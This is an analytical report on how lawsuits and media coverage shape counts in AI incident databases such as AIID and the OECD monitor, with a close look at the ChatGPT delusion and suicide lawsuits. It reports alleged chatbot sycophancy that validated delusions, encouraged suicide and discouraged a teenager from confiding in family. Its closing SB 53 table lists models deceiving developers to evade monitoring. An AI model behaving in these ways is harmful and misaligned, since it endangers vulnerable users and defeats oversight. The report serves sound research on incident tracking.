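The CFPB invited comments on its intake form in November 2025 and again in January 2026. By early February, consumers had to click through three additional pages to file a complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The first page told them, in capital letters, that they must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* explains that they also had to attest that their information was true and that they had already disputed the error.

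Asking people to go to the bureau first is reasonable, since the bureau may fix the error. But the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the bureau says there was no earlier dispute, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*. A bureau can apparently end a complaint about itself with a simple statement, whereas a manufacturer has to give CPSC evidence that a report on SaferProducts.gov is wrong. The bureau might even end a valid complaint by mistake, if it lost the consumer's letter and had no record of the dispute.

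The CFPB announced further measures on June 24, 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system*, 2026). People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number. This makes it harder to file thousands of complaints under invented names, but a credit-repair firm can still ask a real client for the verification code. The phone requirement also hinders people without a mobile phone, some of whom may need the CFPB's help most.

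Another change requires people who file for someone else to disclose their role. Firms that pose as consumers will ignore the requirement, but honest representatives can comply and still have their complaints considered. An analyst could then count those complaints separately, which the "consumer" label on SaferProducts.gov does not allow. The CFPB is also considering a way for companies to return complaints from users who appear to be abusing the process. That would again let a company judge complaints about itself, unless the CFPB reviewed the decision.

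On August 14, 2026, the CFPB said it would stop publishing complaint narratives, the consumers' own accounts of what happened, because they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The narratives had helped ProPublica reporters with several investigations (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*). SaferProducts.gov addresses the objection that reports are one-sided by printing the manufacturer's comment alongside the report.

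Removing the narratives also makes mass filing harder to study. Goodman and Nordin found the litigation-associated reports in VAERS by searching the text. Identical wording in thousands of complaints is the clearest public sign that filers used a template, and without the narratives, outside researchers can no longer check how much of the surge consists of copies.

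## The AI Incident Database and its treatment of lawsuits

The databases described so far take accounts directly from complainants or their lawyers. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reported AI harms run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, mostly takes published documents instead. Anyone can submit one, but editors decide what to do with it. A law firm with 200 clients therefore can't add 200 cases just by filling in a form for each. But it can file 200 lawsuits, and because lawsuits are public and journalists write about them, both the filings and the news stories can be submitted to AIID.

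### How a submission becomes a record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules, last revised on October 1, 2026. The submission form has fields for a source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. The submitter can also propose a date for the event and name an existing incident that the source describes.

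AIID calls each source a report, which can confuse readers who know VAERS, where a report is one person's account of an illness. An AIID report is a newspaper article, a court filing, a regulator's notice or, if nothing better exists, a social media post. Researchers usually count incidents, which are short entries about one harmful event that can each have dozens of reports attached. An editor writes the incident's title and a description of about 500 characters, gives it a date, and lists the companies, people and systems involved.

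Before creating an incident, an editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
2. Does the source show that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which model?
3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
4. Did someone suffer real harm, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The harm must be more than an inconvenience, but it need not be severe. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent, editors will normally treat it as a product error if a lawyer spots it in a draft, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files the draft in court. Editors use a separate category, "issues", for hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

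Lawsuits make the third question difficult. The guide's test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. That is easy to answer when a driverless car hits a parked van, but when a man has killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, a court might need years to decide, and an editor with one newspaper article can't. The editor can establish only that somebody has publicly claimed the chatbot played such a part. Atherton and McGregor accept this limit, writing that AIID records public allegations of harm and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

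AIID requires more than VAERS, because a VAERS reporter doesn't have to claim that the vaccine caused anything. But nobody tests the claim about cause before a case enters either database.

### One event, many reports

AIID's editors check for duplicates by hand, searching for an existing incident before they create a new one. If they find a match, they attach the new source to it as another report. The guide explicitly applies this rule to lawsuits. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance in March and the patient's family sues in October, the complaint should be added to the March incident.

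This rule prevents double counting only when AIID already lists the event. If the lawsuit is the first public account, editors rightly create a new incident, because the event was missing from the archive.

The rules on dates also limit how a wave of lawsuits affects AIID's yearly counts. Editors give an incident the date of the harmful event, or of the first harm in a longer episode. They may use the date of a lawsuit only when they can't establish either. If 50 people sue in 2026 over events in 2025, any new incidents are added to the 2025 total. Anyone who infers trends from AIID's counts has to allow for the totals for past years continuing to grow.

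Atherton and McGregor also tell editors how to word disputed claims:

| What the sources establish | How editors should word it |
|---|---|
| Someone has made an allegation or filed a lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| The company admits the event but not broader wrongdoing | The event as fact, disputed causes and harms as allegations |
| A court or regulator has formally found a violation | The finding as fact |
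| The parties have settled without an admission | Still as an allegation |

Many of these records will probably keep the word "allegedly" permanently, because many American lawsuits end in a settlement. The word helps people who read a record but not people who count records, since alleged and proven harms are counted the same way.

### How a plaintiff's account gets in

Editors build each new incident on a baseline report, the source that best establishes the event. Their first choice is a primary public document. The guide's examples are regulators' notices, court filings, recall reports, official investigations and company disclosures.

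Court filings vary greatly in their value as evidence. When a lawyer files a brief full of invented citations, the brief is both the harmful event and the best proof of it. A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, gives one side's account, written by lawyers who want to win, so it shows what the plaintiff alleges but is weak evidence of what happened.

A strict editor could keep most complaints out of the top class, because the guide calls for documents that directly establish the event. It also tells editors to consider whether a source comes from the harmed party or an opponent, and to watch for confirmation bias, such as accepting a weak allegation because it fits what they already believe about a company. But the ranking of sources doesn't separate complaints from other court filings, so how a complaint is classed depends largely on the editor. Complaints have some advantages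 over reports submitted through a web form. They usually name the plaintiff, a lawyer signs them, and they often give dates and details that someone can check.

Independent reports with clear sourcing rank next. A news story that only summarizes a complaint adds no evidence to it, however reputable the newspaper. Ten such stories would give an incident ten reports that all rely on one plaintiff's claims.

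A plaintiff's account can therefore reach AIID without anyone misusing the form or otherwise acting improperly. For example, a family sues, their lawyers issue a press release, a newspaper covers the case, and a reader who has never met the family submits the article. AIID then has a new incident that rests on one side's allegations.

Readers can also report events to AIID more directly. On its incident pages, such as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1259* (2025), AIID asks readers whether they have "seen something similar". They can submit a variant, meaning another event with the same system, causes and harms as a known incident, even if nobody has reported it elsewhere. This is the closest AIID comes to the VAERS form. But according to the same pages, AIID groups variants under the original incident instead of listing them separately, so even a large number of them should add little to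 the number of incidents.

### Seven lawsuits filed on one day

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits in California state courts against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists them by plaintiff: Shamblin, Irwin, Fox, Enneking, Madden, Brooks and Lacey.

The lawsuits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The survivors said that ChatGPT brought on delusions that led to harms including involuntary commitment, debt and damaged reputations. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users.

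The lawyers sought publicity from the start. In a press release the same day, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) accused ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach". On February 3, 2026, a judge signed an order on a petition to coordinate the lawsuits (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). They are now in a coordinated proceeding (Tech Justice Law, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*), which California courts use to bring similar cases from different counties before one judge, much as the federal claims court brought the autism claims together.

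The AI Incident Database (AIID) already included one of the seven cases. *Incident 1151* concerns Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum who developed a theory of faster-than-light travel with ChatGPT's encouragement and later went to the hospital. The entry came from a *Wall Street Journal* article published before Irwin sued. In keeping with the database's rules, his lawsuit did not lead to a second entry under the tags for ChatGPT users.

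But the editors don't seem to have added the lawsuit to the existing record either. On November 27, 2026, a year after the filing, AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users*, which lists incidents tagged as harming that group, still showed a single report for Irwin. His lawyers had meanwhile amended their complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Someone who relied on the database's one report would not learn that the case had gone to court or what OpenAI said about it.

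Irwin's record also includes ChatGPT's replies to his mother. When she questioned it, it reportedly acknowledged that it had failed to ground him and had contributed to his decline. The *Journal* put this admission in its headline, but it is very weak evidence of cause. The lawsuits themselves complain that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users, and a chatbot with that tendency will probably agree with an upset mother too.

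Zane Shamblin's case was new to AIID. Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, died on July 25, 2025. An editor created the incident on November 8, two days after his parents sued, but dated it to the day of his death. The incident is titled *ChatGPT Allegedly Encouraged 23-Year-Old Texas User's Suicide During Extended Conversations*, and a CNN story is the only report attached. The editor's note cites both the lawsuit and CNN's own investigation, so the complaint contributed to the record even though nobody attached it.

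None of the other five cases appears on the AI Incident Database's page for ChatGPT users. The two remaining adults who died and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey are also missing from its listing for *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*. The database may still have these cases under other tags. But under the guide's rules, seven people harmed at different times and places would normally make seven incidents, and the obvious tags lead to two.

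The AI Incident Database's rules on wording, dates and duplicates were followed in the two cases that are easy to find. The apparent errors are omissions, the opposite of what happened at VAERS. Seven reports from the lawyers would all have been added to VAERS, but their seven well-publicized lawsuits seem to have added one incident to the AI Incident Database under these tags and left another unchanged.

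Editors created both records before the second version of the guide appeared. Atherton and McGregor write that this version keeps the original distinctions and incorporates the editors' existing practice, so it is a reasonable though imperfect standard for judging the records.

### Later lawsuits

AIID's editors also recorded lawsuits filed in 2026. *Incident 1569* (2026) concerns Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. Lines alleges that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus and failed to redirect him when he expressed suicidal intent.

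| Person | Date of the incident | Lawsuit filed | Incident created | Reports attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Irwin | May 26, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | Before the lawsuit | 1 |
| Zane Shamblin | July 25, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | November 8, 2025 | 1 |
| Michael Lines | March 28, 2025 | July 1, 2026 | July 4, 2026 | 1 |

The record on Lines relies more on his complaint than the Shamblin record does on his parents' complaint. The editor took the date from Lines's complaint and linked to it, and the record's only report is a Reuters story about the filing. The title contains "allegedly" and the description attributes the main claims to the complaint, so a careful reader will know where they came from. Although the editor followed the rules, the record is still a plaintiff's account.

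The AI Incident Database's editors often title incidents more cautiously than the press does. Futurism began its headline about the death of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man, with "ChatGPT Killed a Man" and attributed the claim to the lawsuit only at the end of the headline. The database lists this story under an incident titled *Lawsuit Alleged ChatGPT (GPT-4o) Encouraged Colorado Man's Suicide After Prolonged 'AI Companion' Chats*.

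Publicity affects the number of reports much more than the number of incidents. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page lists 47 reports under a single incident, the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The allegation that ChatGPT played a part rests on what victims' families and lawyers said in 2026, and OpenAI has denied responsibility. An analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would give this shooting 47 times the weight of Shamblin's death.

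Adding up reports can also count the same article more than once, because editors can attach one article to several incidents. The AI Incident Database's editors attached *Report 6693*, a *New York Times* article, both to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and to *Incident 1253*, which concerns mental health crises among ChatGPT users in general.

Editors also attached Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI to Incident 1253, in line with the rule against creating a new incident for each lawsuit. But Incident 1253 fits the guide poorly because it rests mainly on OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. Under the guide, a statistical pattern without identifiable events is normally classified as an issue rather than an incident. The record does mention people who were hospitalized or died,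 which may be why an editor accepted it. It counts as one incident in the total, as does Shamblin's death.

The records also differ on who deployed ChatGPT. Under the guide, editors can name either the organization that operated a system or the person who used it. Shamblin's record lists Shamblin himself as the deployer of the system that allegedly harmed him, while the records on Raine and Lines list OpenAI. A researcher who counted only incidents that list OpenAI as the deployer would miss Shamblin's death, although the three allegations are much alike.

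Daniel Atherton, the guide's coauthor, is the only editor named on the records for Irwin, Shamblin and Lines, and on Incident 1253. Having a single editor should make the wording more consistent, but it did not prevent the disagreement over deployers. It also suggests that AIID's coverage depends on very few people's time. Atherton and McGregor list editors' capacity among the things that determine what the archive contains.

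### Finding the lawsuits in the archive

AIID's guide describes no incident field like the FAERS code for lawyers. A researcher would have to search the text, as Goodman and Nordin did at VAERS, and would have the same difficulties. The descriptions of the Raine and Shamblin incidents contain the word "lawsuit". The description for Lines contains "complaint", and the one for Alice Carrier, a Montreal web developer who died in July 2025, contains "sued" and "suit". Irwin's contains none of these words, though he is a plaintiff.

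Such a search would also find incidents that became known without a lawsuit. AIID could have learned of the Florida State University shooting from the news on the day it happened, and only the alleged link with ChatGPT had to come from the families' lawyers. A researcher who removed every record containing a legal word would lose records of some well-documented harms.

It is also hard to tell from the incident pages whether plaintiffs or their lawyers have ever sent AIID a batch of submissions. The pages for Irwin, Shamblin and Lines list the editor but not the person who submitted the article. The guide does provide for a submitter's name and affiliation on each report, so a batch from a law firm should be traceable if the firm identified itself. But a firm would have little reason to submit reports, because press coverage of a lawsuit can be enough to get the incident into the archive.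 The Shamblin and Lines incidents were there within three days of the lawsuits.

If 300 more people sued OpenAI over delusions, each complaint would describe a different person and different conversations, so most could qualify as separate incidents. The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) could write 300 entries, group the cases, or leave most of them out. They have grouped similar cases before, in *Incident 1106*, which covers several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced. Under the guide, separate incidents are preferable when each victim's case is independently documented and useful to find, but editors should not create records merely to increase their number. AIID's count could rise by 300 or by one, depending on the editors' judgment and how much time they had.

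### An automated monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that automatically finds and classifies news about AI harms. The monitor's handling of the same cases shows how much difference AIID's editors make.

Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The death and the lawsuit share one incident in AIID, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192*, which had nine reports by November 2026. The OECD's monitor has at least three:

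- *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), from August;
- *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), from November, when OpenAI's response to the lawsuit was in the news;
- *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), from April, when Raine's mother was campaigning for new laws.

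One death thus became three incidents as the dispute went on. A lawsuit with years of hearings, rulings and appeals could produce many more.

The monitor made the opposite error with the seven lawsuits of November 2025, combining them into one incident, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025). One of the plaintiffs, Allan Brooks of Toronto, already had his own incident from three months before he sued, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). Raine and the people in the seven lawsuits are eight people who account for at least five incidents, so nobody could work out from the number of incidents how many people were harmed.

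The monitor's wording is also less careful than AIID's. Its software explained classifying the seven lawsuits as an incident with a statement that ChatGPT's use was "directly linked" to multiple suicides, although the news it had classified was about what the plaintiffs claimed. The monitor's April 2026 summary presents the claim that ChatGPT encouraged Raine's self-harm as fact. The software does sometimes distinguish allegations from facts. For example, it classified one Japanese article about the Raine lawsuit as background information, on the grounds that the article did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the harm. AIID's editors are slower and miss cases, but they made this distinction much more reliably for these lawsuits.

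### What lawsuits bring to light

Excluding lawsuits would protect AIID from plaintiffs' exaggerations, but it would also remove some of the archive's best evidence. A chat log can show exactly what a chatbot wrote and when. VAERS has nothing comparable for most vaccine injuries, since even a complete medical file records only what happened to the patient. AIID's description of the Raine case draws on transcripts that reportedly show ChatGPT offering empathy, but also giving details of suicide methods and at times discouraging Raine from confiding in his family.

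Such logs also come from outside lawsuits, because users and their families often have access to them. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) described an analysis of Brooks's chats less than three weeks before Brooks sued. The journalist Laura Reiley wrote an essay in *The New York Times* about the conversations her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had with ChatGPT before Rottenberg's suicide, and AIID created an incident from it. People who publish logs can choose which parts to show, whether or not they have a lawyer, but in court the other side can at least ask for the rest.

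A complete log can prove that ChatGPT wrote a particular sentence to someone in distress, but it can't show whether that person would have lived if the reply had been different, which is the guide's test of cause.

Families have more trouble getting a company's internal records. The seven lawsuits refer to warnings inside OpenAI about GPT-4o. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that her daughter's conversations did not trigger a human review. A user's copy of the chat may not show whether software flagged it or an employee read it, but a plaintiff in an American lawsuit can demand documents that would show this.

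Companies sometimes disclose damaging information themselves. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that its systems had flagged violent chats by a user later identified as the suspect. It said that reviewers had looked at the chats and that it had banned the account but had not told the police. Outsiders might never have learned of the review without this disclosure, but a company that volunteers information also decides what to leave out.

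A lawsuit also gives the company a reason to respond publicly. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and argued that he had misused it. The guide encourages editors to add reports that offer a substantially different perspective, so a record that began with a complaint can later include the company's defense. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors are supposed to revise the record or remove it from the incident collection.

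How far this corrects the archive depends on how the cases end. A ruling would let editors state a finding as fact. A settlement may leave the internal documents private and the allegation untested. A dismissal could easily go unrecorded, as Irwin's lawsuit apparently did, because someone has to notice it and submit a source, and an editor has to find time to update the entry.

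## Trends drawn from counts of AI incidents

The lawsuit-driven reports that Goodman and Nordin found in VAERS mattered mainly because people read the yearly counts as a trend. People now read AI incident counts the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists among its main findings that documented incidents "continued to rise".

### Where the counts come from

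The Index takes its yearly figures from AIID, which depends on a small group of people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of AIID's 5,866 submissions, and anonymous contributors had sent the other 934. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so a subject that gets more coverage will probably get more entries.

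The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from the public and relies on volunteer editors. Longterm Wiki's *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as an independent public database. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so a well-publicized dispute can presumably be included before anyone has established that harm occurred.

The OECD's monitor takes its entries from news coverage, not submissions. It uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A language model then classifies groups as describing an incident or a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm. When Mengesha and colleagues counted the monitor's entries, 5,312 of the 14,530 were hazards.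 The entries for December 1, 2026, in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a plan, not yet linked to any harm, to put a data center in orbit.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort AIID's incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. It collects no cases of its own, so the gaps in AIID's data carry over to its trends.

| Count | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
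| AIID, incidents per year | 233 (2024) | 362 (2025) | 55% |
| AIID, all incidents | 1,200 (October 2025) | 1,460 (mid-2026) | 22% |
| OECD monitor, incidents and hazards | 18,712 (end of October 2026) | 19,533 (December 2, 2026) | 4% |

### How people read them

*Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), published by the trade blog CloudTweaks, asserts that the rise in AIID's incident count "is not an artefact of expanded media attention" but reflects the scale of deployment. But AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, told TIME that the rise is partly due to more media scrutiny (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026).

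Claims about trends can also gain authority as other people repeat them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post by Atherton that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran a story headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". According to the paper, the "study" was an informal blog post. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative co-wrote the paper and also worked on the one by Mengesha and colleagues, so this criticism comes partly from inside AIID. In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor writes that central banks and intergovernmental organizations now rely on the database.

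Stanford HAI notes that AIID and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase, although they track incidents differently. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely mainly on news reports and probably share many sources. The agreement between FAERS and the European database over isotretinoin had a similar weakness. The OECD also describes a separate method for incidents before November 2024, so the new method may account for some of the change in its monthly figures since then.

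Lawsuits can't explain most of the rise in AIID's total. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to MIT, and many of those incidents are scams. But lawsuits could still account for most reports in a small category, as they did for thimerosal at VAERS. Booth reports that incidents involving people's interactions with computers, the category that includes chatbot delusions, rose in 2025 while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell.

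### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognizes it as a failure of AI.
3. A record of it exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

Biases at the six stages multiply. If half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, one harm in 64 would reach the database. If publicity then caused every case to pass two of the stages, one in 16 would reach it, and the count would quadruple without any additional harm.

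The paper lists biases of visibility, detection, media interest, geography and language, along with companies' incentives to stay silent and victims' unequal ability to make themselves heard. Dramatic harms from consumer products to English-speaking victims are the most likely to enter a database, while slow, diffuse harms to people in poorly covered places are the least likely.

The paper gives "algorithmic bias cases pursued through litigation" a moderate chance of inclusion. Such cases are detectable and leave a record, but it may be hard to show that an algorithm was responsible, or the facts may not become public. That rating doesn't fit every lawsuit. A family's suit over a teenager's death after months of conversations with ChatGPT is much closer to the paper's description of a highly visible incident. Filing a complaint also gets a case through several filters at once, because the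 complaint blames the AI system, creates a lasting record and is usually public.

### One campaign, three trends

Suppose ten incidents of a certain kind happen every year, and newspapers report them and editors enter them in the same year. In the last quarter of 2026, a law firm makes 15 older cases public, five each from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The editors enter five of these that year and the other ten in 2027.

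| Year | By date of event | By date of first report | By date of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 2024 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 2025 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 2027 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Each column contains the same 65 incidents. Counting them by date of first report seems to show a sudden crisis in 2026. The effect is even stronger by quarter, because the campaign quarter would have 17 or 18 incidents instead of the usual two or three. Counting by date of entry makes the problem seem to get steadily worse for two years, although the second increase comes only from the editors' backlog.

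The date of the event is the best of the three for studying harm, and it is the one AIID uses. But counting by that date shows a third fewer incidents in 2026 than in 2025. A company might credit its new safety features for the drop, which could be false because there may be cases from 2026 that no lawyer has publicized yet. The counts for earlier years also grow. Someone who downloaded the data in September 2026 would have found ten incidents in each earlier year, and someone who downloaded it in 2028 would find 15.

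A long gap between incident and report would help an analyst recognize the campaign. AIID charts this gap, which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time from the incident to the publication of its first report. In the example, 15 incidents with gaps of one to three years would appear in a single quarter.

How a database merges reports can matter as much as the choice of date. Suppose each of the 15 cases gets three news stories by the end of 2026, while each of the year's ordinary incidents gets one.

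| Treatment of the 15 cases | Entries first reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| One entry for the whole campaign | 11 |
| One entry per person | 25 |
| One entry per news story | 55 |

AIID's rules could justify either of the first two results. The OECD's software can come closer to the last, because it processes news in a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the software may treat articles published further apart as separate events. It can also split news from a single day. Two of the OECD monitor's entries for December 1, 2026, appear to describe the same series of attacks on Canadian government networks, and one of them also includes a British test of AI hacking. The monitor also listed two new lawsuits as incidents that day, one by parents against Google and one by New Mexico against xAI, although the alleged harms happened earlier.

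Counting reports instead of incidents would avoid deciding which reports to merge, but a heavily covered event such as the Florida State University shooting would count dozens of times. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 AIID reports on 815 incidents, nearly five per incident. It tested software that suggests which existing incident a new report belongs to, which could reduce the editors' backlog.

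The choice of date also affects trends in real data. When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving car incidents by the date of the event, the rate rose by about 44% every three years in one of their models. When they counted by the date of the report, the trend was downward. A simpler straight-line fit to the event dates showed no clear trend. These incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, whereas the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, so the choice of date probably matters much less for deepfakes. Reports based on injury lawsuits are likely to have delays similar to those for self-driving cars, or longer.

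### Declaring phases

Abraham and colleagues wanted to replace raw counts with something like the stages of an epidemic. They define six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence;
- rare occurrence;
- rapid expansion, with no effective controls;
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common;
- endemic and mitigated;
- rare and mitigated.

The method first scales up the counts for recent months, because some incidents from those months have not yet been reported. It then adjusts for use and media attention where data allow, and assigns a phase based on the level of incidents and the direction of the trend over three months.

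They tested it on 75 self-driving car incidents in AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days, so the team could compare AIID with a record that doesn't depend on journalists. The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is probably because AIID includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision.

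The state's records and AIID differed most on Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the state's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In AIID, the measure of risk rose, though not by a statistically significant amount, because news outlets covered the suspension. A lawsuit over a product that its maker has already withdrawn could raise the measure in the same way.

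No official record of deepfake incidents exists, so the team used 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs, and attention from Google searches for "deepfake". They concluded that the problem moved from dormant to endemic in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. The shift still appeared after many changes to the model's settings, but the label for the new phase depended on the number of phases in the rules. Those months are endemic and *mitigated* under the six-phase rules, but *unmitigated* under a simplified version with three phases. The team chose the second label because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk, which is a reasonable judgment but not a result of the model.

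A legal campaign could distort this method's estimates. Searches for "deepfake" rise with public interest, but a law firm can contact hundreds of clients without affecting search volume. The correction for delays assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. If 15 old cases arrive at once, the typical delay will look longer, and the model may then raise its counts for recent months to allow for late reports that never come. The paper recommends better models for delays that change over time.

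They propose that panels of experts read the incident reports and use the statistics as one source of evidence, rather than letting a formula declare phases on its own. In their own trial, the main turning points in California, according to an expert reading of AIID, were Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is a fairly easy test for people who already know the industry's history. Still, a person reading 15 new entries would notice if they all cited the same law firm, which a model given only monthly totals could not detect.

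### More harm, more use or more attention

Experts would also need to know how many people use a system. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times, 100 of those uses cause harm, and one harm in ten reaches the database. The count is 10. It will rise to 20 if use doubles, if the chatbot becomes twice as dangerous, or if lawyers and journalists double the share of harms that reach the database. Only in the second case has the chatbot become worse.

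Dividing incident counts by use removes the effect of growth, but the resulting rate still depends on both how dangerous each use is and what share of harms people record, and a lawsuit changes that share. California's figures for self-driving cars are unusual because they cover both miles driven and collisions that companies must report. AIID incidents per million miles fell slightly between December 2020 and November 2024, but the fall was not statistically significant.

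The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news. Its monitor's home page says this share has fallen, even though incidents seem to get more attention. Using a share adjusts for the overall growth in AI coverage. But the share would fall in a month with many product launches and rise during a wave of lawsuits, even if the number of injuries stayed the same. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also uses shares. It sorts coverage into 14 themes and classes each theme's share as increasing, intermittent or declining. As with the PRR, a rise in one theme makes the others seem to shrink.

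Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and use separately, then classify the problem by how each is changing. If use is growing, for example, they call the problem "escalating" when harm per use is also growing and "mitigating" when harm per use is falling. Their main example is US conversations in which people seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage these.

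| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| OECD cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Matching entries rose sixfold in AIID and almost tenfold in the OECD monitor, while the estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds. AIID had only 12 matching entries in 2025, so a campaign that publicized 15 cases could more than double the year's count. The team classified the trend as mitigating because harmful responses fell from 60% of these conversations to about 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, the probability of that classification was about 59% under their model.

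The improvement in that example comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures. The team assumed that 0.15% of all chatbot users discuss suicide each week, as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. They also used OpenAI's tests to estimate that the share of undesirable responses fell from about 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October, and they applied these rates to every company's chatbots. If OpenAI's tests overstate the improvement, or if other chatbots improved less, the problem could be getting worse. OpenAI is also the defendant in many of the lawsuits, so the count of cases and the figures needed to interpret it both come partly from parties to the same dispute.

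## Public reports to governments about AI incidents

AIID and the OECD monitor depend mostly on news coverage, so they usually miss incidents that no journalist hears about. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, lets members of the public report some AI incidents directly to the state. Its reporting channel is open to anyone, as VAERS is, but it accepts a much narrower range of events and keeps the reports confidential.

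### What people can report

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must provide a way to report a "critical safety incident". The law applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A report must include four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
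3. a short, plain description;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The second item requires the reporter to explain how the event fits a legal definition, a hurdle that VAERS doesn't have. The definition covers four kinds of event.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
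| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm, presumably on a catastrophic scale |
| A developer or user loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

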